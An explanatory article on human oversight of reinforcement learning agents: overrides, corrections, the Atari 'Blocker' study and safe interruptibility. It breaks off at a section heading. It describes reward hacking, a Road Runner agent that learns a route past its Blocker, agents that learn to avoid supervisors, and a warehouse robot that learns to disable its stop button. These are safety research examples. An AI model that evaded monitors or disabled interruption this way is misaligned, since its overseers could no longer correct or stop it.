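# Human feedback during deployment as a safety mechanism for reinforcement learning agents

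## What it means to correct, override or score an agent in use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to play backgammon and Go, control robots, and tune chat assistants. Most of that learning happens before anyone relies on the system. Once it is in use, there are usually people nearby, such as a safety driver ready to take the wheel, an operator at a screen, or a customer with a thumbs-down button. Human feedback during deployment is anything these people do that reaches the system. It is appealing as a safety mechanism because no designer can list every situation in advance. Someone who recognises trouble when it appears should be able to step in, and the system should learn from it. Whether this makes anyone safer depends largely on what the person is able to do,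 and on what happens when the person is no longer there.

### A delivery robot and the person watching it

An agent is a system that acts, such as a robot that delivers groceries along a town's pavements while one person in an office watches its camera feed. The robot's state is everything about its current situation that affects what happens next, including its location, the traffic and its battery charge. In each state, the robot picks an action, such as driving on or waiting. The state then changes and the robot receives a numerical reward, for example plus 20 for a delivery, minus 1 for a long wait or minus 50 for a collision. The rule that picks an action in each state is called the policy. In a modern robot, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the policy receives more reward.

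Reward covers what has just happened. Value covers what the agent can expect to collect from here on, and it is value that drives the choice of action. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formulas. The return of one journey $\tau$ adds up its rewards step by step:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards.

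Suppose the robot is at a kerb, with $\gamma$ set to 1 to keep the sums short. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses 1 point and then delivers, so waiting has a value of 19. If it crosses at once, it has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a cyclist, which ends the journey. Crossing has a value of 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 50, or 19.3, so the robot crosses.

Nothing has malfunctioned, because the designer set the penalty for a collision at 50 points and waiting scores higher only if the penalty is above 80. The person at the screen does not need to know the right penalty to regard driving at a cyclist as a catastrophic action, unacceptable even once, even while the robot is still learning.

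Assigning the wrong value to an outcome is only one way for a reward to go wrong. If the delivery bonus depends on a sensor in the lid, the agent earns as much for tipping the groceries into a hedge as for handing them over. Raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not want is called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the difficulty of writing a good reward function as a main reason for involving people in the process.

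### Stopping it, steering it, marking it

The supervisor, the person watching the agent, can give three kinds of feedback. An override stops or replaces the agent's action, for example by blocking a single command, halting the robot or taking the joystick. A correction is an action the supervisor supplies in place of the agent's, which the agent can later learn from. If the supervisor grabs the joystick and steers around a cyclist, grabbing the joystick is an override, and the path steered is a correction if the software records it. A score judges what the agent did without supplying another action, such as a number, a thumbs-down or a user's acceptance of an edit.

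Correcting, overriding or scoring an agent can prevent a harm now and change the policy for later, but feedback that does one does not necessarily do the other. An override that arrives in time saves the cyclist but does not by itself change the policy, so the next day, at the same kerb, the robot will compare 19.3 with 19 and set off again.

An intervention changes the policy only if the system stores it and trains on it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The learning algorithm can treat the intervention as evidence that the behaviour just before it was bad, or it can learn from what the person did instead. A bare emergency stop provides only the evidence of bad behaviour. The robot can learn that crossing was wrong, but not whether it should have waited or taken the footbridge. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues class emergency stops as a supplement, with too little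 information to learn a reward from on their own. Even so, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats a block as strong negative feedback, citing a study in which a person watched agents learn Atari games and blocked their catastrophic actions.

Corrections carry more information, but they require more of the person, who must be able to do the task. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve the word "correction" for a better version supplied after the act, and call help during the act an "intervention". Steering the robot live protects the cyclist in its way, while drawing a better path on a map that evening protects only later cyclists. But when someone intervenes, nobody sees what the robot would have done. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this can only be estimated. The robot may have been about to brake, so not every override can be counted as an accident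 averted.

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, distinguishes feedback during a task, which lets the agent adapt immediately, from feedback afterwards, which has no effect on the completed task. A supervisor who presses a minus key as a delivery robot edges off the kerb might still change its next few moves, if the robot learns fast enough. A customer's one-star rating that evening is too late to change the delivery. It also raises the problem of credit assignment, working out which earlier action a reward or score refers to, because one rating covers all 1,200 one-second steps of a twenty-minute delivery. Scoring every step would solve this problem, but almost nobody would be willing to do it.

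An agent's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, can change while the network's weights stay fixed, as they do after release in most commercial agents. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) pair a model whose weights are fixed with an external memory. After each task the agent receives either a single bit of feedback (right or wrong) or, when it has failed, that bit and the correct sequence of actions. An automatic checker supplies this feedback, standing in for a customer who confirms a fix or an expert who reviews a ticket. The agent then writes a short rule that it can look up in similar cases. Because these rules can change how the agent acts, frozen weights do not guarantee that its policy will stay the same.

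### Preferences collected before release

The best-known use of human feedback comes earlier in a system's life. Developers show raters two answers from a chat assistant, or two clips of a robot, and ask which is better. The usual model of the rater's choice, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, is the Bradley–Terry model. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the returns of the two clips, it puts the chance that the rater picks the first at

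$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The rater prefers the first clip about 88% of the time if it is truly worth 2 points more than the second, and 50% of the time if the two are equally good. Developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts reward, to make the choices they collected as likely as possible. Then they train the policy to earn high reward from that model. This is the common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

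Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which the agent never has to wait for the person and the person doesn't have to be present continuously. This is a large practical advantage, because raters can work through thousands of clips at their own pace and a collision in a simulator hurts nobody. But it also means that a rater comparing two clips of a bad crossing cannot intervene in either.

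The clips are also limited to situations the developers had available, which may not include a street where a market stall blocks the kerb every Thursday. This gap between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets is called distribution shift. Feedback during deployment has the advantage of coming from the new situations. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot that arrives already trained but still has to learn where its new owners keep things and what they want it to leave alone. No rater could have given the manufacturer this information. Metz and colleagues regard pairwise comparison as a very limited form of feedback, and expect people to interact with agents at various stages of training and deployment.

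After release, a company can feed its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down into a reward model mathematically much like the one it built from paid raters before release. The differences are who is judging and whether anything is at stake while they judge. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues call human involvement active when the person watches the agent and can take over on their own judgement, and passive when the person ranks recordings or helps when the agent asks. They argue that passive involvement leaves the risk unbounded in a task such as driving. That is fair for a car learning on a real road, but much less so for one learning in a simulator.

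### Safe while watched, safe alone

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines its subject as learning policies that maximise expected return where it matters to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two different kinds of safety. Safety under supervision is how rarely harm occurs while a person is watching and able to override the agent, and safety after supervision is how rarely it occurs when the resulting policy acts with no one watching.

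Suppose a policy attempts a dangerous crossing $a$ times in 1,000 deliveries, the supervisor stops a share $c$ of those attempts, and every attempt that goes ahead does harm. Under supervision there are $a(1-c)$ harms. Take the supervisor away and there are $a$, or whatever $a$ has become if the policy has learned in the meantime. Here are two robots with invented numbers:

| Per 1,000 deliveries | Attempts while watched | Stopped | Harms while watched | Harms once alone |
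|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A: alert supervisor, no learning | 50 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Robot B: delayed video, learns from each stop and collision | 50 | 30 | 20 | 2 |

Robot A has an excellent record because of its supervisor. Without the supervisor, harms increase fiftyfold. Robot B hurts twenty people while it learns, but then becomes much safer than Robot A to leave unsupervised. Which robot is better depends on whether anyone plans to withdraw the supervisor, and companies do plan to. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that Coco Robotics launched a delivery robot in February 2026 that drives itself rather than relying on remote human drivers.

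Robot A's figure of 50 may even overstate its ability. If a supervisor has always steered the robot back to the pavement, it has never had to get out of the middle of a road by itself, and it will sometimes end up there when no one is supervising it.

The intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a person is in control, is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out the time spent watching. If each of Robot A's deliveries takes twenty minutes and each of the 49 stops lasts ten seconds, a person is in control for about 0.04% of the time, but somebody had to watch all 333 hours to catch those 49 moments. A falling intervention rate can mean that the robot has improved or that the supervisor has stopped looking. Peng and colleagues take the absence of intervention as a sign that the agent is doing what the person wants, and they acknowledge that their method assumes people stay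 attentive throughout and always demonstrate the right action.

### Where training stops

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, define deployment as putting a trained policy into its intended operating environment, where it makes real decisions. The norm in reinforcement learning is to stop learning at that point and retrain only when performance has slipped too far, an approach they call "train-then-fix". In practice, learning and deployment are not always separate. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's life into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, but note that developers may repeat the cycle. They add that even at deployment, developers must choose between continued learning, a fixed policy and retraining when the environment changes.

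The argument for a fixed policy is largely about safety, since engineers can test it at length and catalogue its failures before deployment. Behdin and colleagues reply that the robot and its surroundings change after deployment. The robot's wheels wear down, the council changes the rules on where it may drive, and pedestrians who have learned that it always gives way start stepping out in front of it. A fixed policy then either performs worse or needs people to update it, and both carry risks.

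Continued learning is not necessarily the safer choice, because an agent that updates itself every night also makes its earlier test results out of date. Behdin and colleagues, who argue for continued learning, recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. They also limit their argument to deployments with a reward signal that the designers can trust, which a supervisor eight hours into a shift may struggle to provide.

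Much of the research on overrides and corrections falls between training and deployment. Researchers put an agent that is still learning into the setting where it is meant to work, or a simulation of it, and a person guards it while it learns. The number of accidents in that period, considered alongside the human time required, measures safety under supervision but not how the policy behaves alone. To measure that, researchers have to stop updating the policy, remove the person and run a separate test, and the result holds only for situations like those in the test. Peng and colleagues measure both, counting crashes during training with a person at the controls and then testing the agent with no human involvement.

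Other evidence comes from policies that do not learn during deployment, such as one controlling a test car with a safety driver. Those records can show how reliably people catch errors, but not whether their feedback improves the policy. Product logs, such as user ratings of chat assistants, cover far more people than any laboratory study could. They can show whether users prefer the next version, but that preference does not establish that the new version harms fewer of them.

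Three difficulties arise in nearly all of this work: quality, latency and scale. Human feedback is imperfect because people tire, disagree and miss things, and some of their demonstrations are wrong. Latency is the time between the agent's action and the moment the human response takes effect. Coco's robot can reach 13 miles per hour on a street, and at that speed it travels nearly six metres during a one-second delay. Scale is a problem because a person who has to watch agents constantly to be able to stop them can supervise only a few, however rarely they need help.

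## Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

A person cannot watch a learning agent forever, so *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested on three Atari games whether a few hours of human supervision could train a program to take over. A person blocked the agent's catastrophic actions for about four and a half hours, and a classifier trained on those decisions then did the blocking. The aim was for an agent to learn a game without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent without prior knowledge or a model of its surroundings cannot do this, because it learns that an action is catastrophic only by trying it or something similar.

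### From the person to the Blocker

At each time step, the agent observes the current state $s$ and proposes an action $a$. The person sees both before the action reaches the game. If the action looks acceptable, the person lets it through and the agent receives its usual reward. If it looks catastrophic, the person sends a safe action $a^*$ to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward. The software stores the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.

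Once the person has made enough decisions, the researchers pause the game and train the Blocker, an image-recognition network that predicts from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it. They test the Blocker on decisions held out of training. If it does well, it permanently takes over blocking actions and giving penalties from the person. Because it uses only the screen and the action, it can also guard a different agent playing the same game.

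This approach assumes that each action can wait for a person's decision. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down while the person was watching, and they rule out using it for tasks that are inherently fast. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the study's lead author says that even a safety driver in a self-driving car may struggle to notice a problem and act in time. His example of a suitable task is a chatbot, where a person could review each reply before the user sees it.

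The Blocker scores each action from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold chosen by the researchers. Suppose a fatal move in an unusual position scores 0.3, while a harmless move close to danger scores 0.4. Any threshold low enough to block the fatal move also blocks the harmless one. Saunders and colleagues cared far more about missed catastrophes than about needless blocks, so they started with a very low threshold and raised it only until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game.

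Robotics researchers face the same trade-off today. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that work from a compressed summary of a system's observations. If a safe action and a dangerous one look identical in that summary, a filter tuned to let very few failures through will block both.

### Three games

Atari games involve no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

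Two of the paper's authors watched the agent play, and the Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. When the Blocker rejected an action in Pong, it moved the paddle up instead. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it made the agent choose again, but it never blocked the action it rated least dangerous.

With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At that rate, an agent that trains for millions of frames will still die hundreds of times, which falls short of the study's standard of zero.

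The Pong result is the most thoroughly tested of the three. The researchers put the same Blocker in front of several other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every attempt to enter the zone. Pong is also a very easy case, since whether a move is catastrophic depends on little more than the height of the paddle.

### Why a large penalty was not enough

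For comparison, Saunders and colleagues tested a simpler method that kept the penalty but dropped the blocking after an initial phase. A person blocked every catastrophe during that phase, and afterwards the agent was free to cause them but lost points each time. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. Such a large penalty was impossible in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm cut every reward to plus or minus 1. Catastrophes became rarer in all three games but never stopped, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty, unlike the delivery robot's, was large enough.

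One possible explanation is chance, since the Pong agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and will occasionally pick a very unlikely one. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because later training overwrites it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers counted how often the agent guarded by the Blocker attempted a catastrophe with the randomness on or off and with learning on or off.

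| How the agent chose actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning led to more attempts at catastrophic actions, which suggests that chance was not the main cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts both with and without randomness, which strongly suggests that the cause was forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

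Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues explain why this happens in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). As an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, it collects more and more experience that doesn't include one. Old examples of the catastrophe drop out of the training data or shrink to a tiny share of it, and then nothing prevents the policy from drifting back to the actions that caused it. They compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember to avoid them.

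Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s')$ that the next state $s'$ will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, and it keeps the dangerous ones permanently. The agent's value estimates then train towards

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fear. Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model costs little. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the best policy is in a dangerous state with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the loss in average reward is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. In the Atari game Asteroids, their agent scored higher and had fewer catastrophes. But the fear model gets its examples from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can only prevent repeats. The Blocker,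 trained on actions that a person stopped in time, can prevent the first one as well.

The Blocker has to stay because the agent forgets. Saunders suggested in the 2020 interview that the agent should eventually stop proposing blocked actions, which would make it safe to deploy. The bottom row of the table supports him for one frozen policy in Pong. But the swings in probability suggest that the timing of the freeze matters a great deal, because developers could freeze the policy when the probability is 0.3. Like the closely supervised delivery robot, this agent also had no practice at getting out of trouble.

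### The top right corner of Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying. If it loses a life at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it can score more than on the harder second level. This is reward hacking, and a Blocker that stopped every death would prevent it. If the Blocker misses some deaths, the agent's random exploration effectively searches for them.

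The agent eventually found a way around an early version of the Blocker. Deaths were rare for most of training, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. Such distribution shift is usually accidental, but here the agent was rewarded for moving towards it.

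The researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames of human decisions, then retrained the Blocker. Average deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. For both Road Runner and Space Invaders, they found some of the mistakes by checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. The labelers were researchers who had designed the task and were playing it in slow motion, but their mistakes still accounted for most of the deaths. A bored supervisor watching at full speed would presumably make more mistakes.

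### Four hours or 110 days

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train a Blocker with a short formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, and their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

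The $\rho$ of 166 comes from an agent at the start of training, when it often enters the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent has learned to keep away, and $\rho$ rises to about 100,000. If the researchers had started labelling then, teaching the network that the paddle should not go too low would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

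A safer agent therefore increases the human time the Blocker requires, because the person has to watch more uneventful play to see each mistake. This is a particular problem for deployment. A company will normally train its agent for a long time before release, and the errors that remain may be serious but so rare that a supervisor might see only a handful in a year.

Even an agent new to the game can become cautious before the person has blocked enough dangerous actions. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and after a few blocks it stayed to the left of the first barrier, where it never lost points. It hardly ever reached the other two barriers, so the person had little to block there. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

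In all three games, the agent could cause the catastrophes from the start of training. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take a year or more, and concluded that their method, as it stood, would not scale to such games. Saunders said in 2020 that when new dangers appear late in training, either the person has to watch throughout or something has to detect the new situation and call the person back.

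### Making catastrophes easier to find

Most of the later reductions in human time come from showing the Blocker more dangerous situations per hour. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reused the formula for estimating human time on simulated pucks, robot arms and four-legged walkers. They sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle, and hid the environment's penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to keep away too soon. The labels were also very easy to give, taking about 0.1 seconds each. The human phase took roughly three hours for the puck and the arm, and five for the walker.

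Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, went further with a real robot arm. People deliberately steered it into failures, such as pushing a supposedly fragile object into a wall. They also recorded recoveries and successful runs, for a total of 30 to 60 minutes of human work per task. The researchers used these recordings to train a failure predictor and a separate policy that takes over when the predictor flags a likely failure. Over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, failures that would have needed a person's help fell by 73.1% on average compared with the same learner without these safeguards. That is a very good result for an hour's work, though about a quarter of the failures remained. The method also depends on failures that people are willing to stage, which excludes dangerous ones such as a delivery robot hitting a cyclist.

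*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) replaces the agent that the person watches with one that plans using a learned model of its environment. The model predicts the next state and reward for each action. A person blocks the agent's bad actions for up to 1,000 steps, and then a Blocker takes over. Later, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent starts from the planning agent's successful runs and continues under the same Blocker.

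The tests used two small grid worlds. In one, an island, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planner's behaviour agreed with the person in 89% of test cases, compared with 78% for a Blocker trained on an ordinary agent's behaviour. With 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%. The full system had 22 catastrophes on the island during training, while an ordinary agent with a Blocker had 157. On the other grid, the counts were 7 and 54.

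The Blocker accounts for only part of the reduction in catastrophes. On the island, an ordinary agent had 188 catastrophes without a Blocker and 157 with one. The planner had 100 without a Blocker and 22 with one. Those 22 occurred even though the Blocker had caught every bad action in its test set and the map had only a few dozen squares. Prakash and colleagues note that a Blocker can hardly learn to stop every unsafe action in every state, particularly in states the agent has never visited.

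*Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) uses a "parent" instead of a Blocker. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses, proposes two actions and asks the parent which is better. The parent can also reject both. The agent asks with probability $p^f$, where $f$ is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. If $p$ is 0.5, the agent always asks the first time, asks with probability 0.5 after one question, and almost never asks after ten. If $p$ is 0.99, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten questions. The parent also compares pairs of recorded clips afterwards. The agent trains directly on the parent's preferences instead of maximizing a reward, so it has no incentive to try a rejected action again.

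Frye and Feige trained agents 1,000 times with each method on a similar island, and counted drownings before the agent had learned the best policy:

| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Clip comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Clip comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

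The most cautious agent needed 49 human answers and died less than once on average, while the agent that learned only from clips needed 51 and died 47 times on average. The cautious agent died less often because it got its answers before acting.

The number of answers is far smaller than the 20,000 labels for Pong, but the task is also far smaller. The parent was a program that gave perfect answers, so the experiment measured how many questions the method needs, not how well a person would answer them. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), a post from Faculty, the company where both researchers worked, acknowledged that they still had to test whether the method used human input efficiently enough to be practical.

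Fewer human interventions do not always mean less danger. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) trained a model to take over most of a person's interventions on a real robot arm, and human-controlled steps fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of the total. The model steps in when the robot has stopped making progress, which saves labour, but the robot may not have been in danger.

### When the last moment is too late

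Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that are locally avoidable, meaning that a different action just beforehand can prevent them. For example, the paddle in Pong can always turn back at the edge of the forbidden zone. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. To prevent that, the person would need to be good at Pong, and the Blocker would have to recognise a mistake long before its consequences appeared on the screen. With locally avoidable catastrophes, the person only needs to see that something bad is about to happen, which takes no skill at the game. The researchers expected their method to be most useful in such cases. Driving involves both kinds of catastrophe, since a car on ice may be unable to avoid a crash well before it hits anything.

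Xu and colleagues tested the difference with two versions of a sliding puck that must not touch a barrier. One can stop within a single step, while the other has the same top speed but much weaker brakes and needs about a dozen steps. They gave the 2017 method the same Blocker and the same way of choosing substitute actions as their own method. The 2017 method protected the first puck but not the second, and did not reliably protect the arm or the walker.

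Their own method uses a learned model of the environment to simulate where the current policy will lead, up to ten steps ahead. If the Blocker predicts a catastrophe anywhere along that path, a planner takes over immediately. This almost eliminated catastrophes for both pucks. It also made labeling easier, because the person only had to mark the obstacle and the model accounted for the braking distance. The researchers still had to choose how far ahead to look for each task, and if they look too few steps ahead, the planner again takes over too late.

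More recent work tries to calculate when failure becomes unavoidable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) combines a failure classifier with a learned model of the world, and uses the model's predictions to work out from which states the robot can still avoid failure. This calculation depends on the model's accuracy. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that in unfamiliar situations such models can predict false futures and rate them as safe, so the filter misses even kinds of failure it has encountered before. This is much like the corner in Road Runner. In a simulated task in *When World Models Lie* (2026), one such filter intervened only after a vase had tilted too far to save. Allowing for the model's estimated errors made the filter act earlier, and failures fell sharply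 without much loss of performance.

The timing of human takeovers can also give early warning, because people usually step in before a failure. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a network to predict when the operator of a robot hand would take control, and penalised the policy for heading towards those situations. In a drawer-pulling task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps late in training, compared with 11.3% without the predictions. The researchers then disabled the takeover pedal, leaving the operator only an emergency stop. The hand succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 without the predictions.

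These numbers come from one training run per method and a single operator, who knew which method was running. Yin and colleagues warn that the predictions reflect that operator's habits and may need adjusting for someone more or less cautious. A policy that loses points for takeovers may also learn to avoid the supervisor instead of the danger.

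## Interrupting an agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption

An agent that loses reward whenever someone stops it can reduce the loss by behaving better or by avoiding the person who stops it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the boxes outside matter more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. These interventions are meant only to keep the robot dry, but they lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort boxes.

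An agent can also learn to invite interruptions. If warehouse staff finish the delivery for any robot they stop, and the software credits the delivery to the robot, the robot gets the reward with less work. A car that is learning to drive can similarly receive reward while a person drives it.

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Interruptibility* (2017) treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes. He writes that an agent that people interrupt "must not learn to avoid future interruptions". Orseau and Armstrong also require that it not learn to seek them.

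### A button that replaces the action

Orseau and Armstrong propose making an interruption look, in the agent's records, like the agent's own choice. When the supervisor presses the red button, the software temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, while the agent's environment works as before.

The initiation function $I(s)$, between 0 and 1, sets whether an interruption should start in state $s$, for example because someone has pressed the button. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ then picks the actions, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. A third quantity, $\theta_t$, caps the probability that the interruption takes effect at time $t$. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the policy it actually follows is

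$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Safe interruptibility is a condition on $\pi$. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened to the agent up to time $t$, interruptions included. Let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the reward it can expect from then on if it follows $\pi$ and nobody interrupts it again, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the same assumption. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some schedule of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 gives

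$$V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

The agent eventually chooses as if nobody will ever stop it again, no matter how often people have stopped it before. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap from this behavior shrink to zero on average over time.

The cap $\theta_t$ lets the agent explore. If a supervisor stopped every run at the same corridor, the agent would never find out what lies beyond it, so the button has to fail occasionally, especially early on. One schedule that satisfies the proofs sets the failure rate at $c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c$ at 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. The software decides at random at each step whether to obey the button, so if one press is ignored, holding the button down will probably stop the agent on the next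 step, but a single step may be enough to hit a cyclist. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the button could become reliable faster.

None of this is necessary if the agent learns the best policy before the designers add the button, because an agent whose policy no longer changes cannot learn to avoid interruption. The problem arises when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and a choice of two routes

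Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of the values $Q(s,a)$ and adjust one entry after each step. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Q-learning moves the entry towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which uses the best action available in $s'$, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa moves the entry towards

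$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the agent really takes next. Researchers call Q-learning off-policy, because it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, and during training that policy includes the interruptions.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a shelf. The direct route gives a reward of 1, but it passes through a corridor where a supervisor stops half of the runs, and a stopped run gives no reward. A detour gives a reward of 0.8, because it is longer, and takes the robot past a switch that disables the stop button. The discount factor is 1.

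Inside the corridor, the robot can continue, which is worth 1, or stop, which is worth 0. When the supervisor steps in, the software replaces "continue" with "stop" and records "stop", so Q-learning and Sarsa both learn the correct values for these two actions. They differ in the value they assign to the previous step, entering the corridor. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, which is 1. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot took, and because it continued half the time and stopped the other half, the result is 0.5. The Sarsa robot therefore takes the detour and disables the button.

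Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change and call the result Safe-Sarsa. Its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on the agent. Once the robot has stopped exploring, its policy always chooses "continue", so the corridor is worth 1 again.

| Learning rule | How the software records a stop | Direct route | Detour | Robot chooses |
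|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Replaced action | 1 | 0.8 | Direct route |
| Sarsa | Replaced action | 0.5 | 0.8 | Detour |
| Safe-Sarsa | Replaced action | 1 | 0.8 | Direct route |
| Q-learning | Event in the environment | 0.5 | 0.8 | Detour |

In the bottom row, Q-learning fails too. Suppose the stop button cuts power to the wheels, but the learning software has no record of this. When the robot chooses "continue", it stays where it is, and the software records a reward of 0 for that action. Over many runs, "continue" earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its value falls to 0.5. Taking the maximum doesn't help, because "continue" is still the best action in the corridor and its own value has fallen. The supervisor does the same thing in both cases, so the difference in the robot's later behaviour comes from what the software records.

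How the software records a stop also matters when the agent invites interruptions. If an interruption only picks from actions the agent could have taken itself, it can never earn more than the best policy, so a fully trained agent gains nothing from it. But staff who carry the robot's box to the shelf do something the robot could not, so even a fully trained robot could gain from their interruption.

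Deleting the interrupted runs does not reliably solve the problem, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. If a supervisor stops a delivery robot every time a cyclist is coming, the remaining runs contain only clear crossings, so driving straight out looks perfectly safe.

### What the proof assumes

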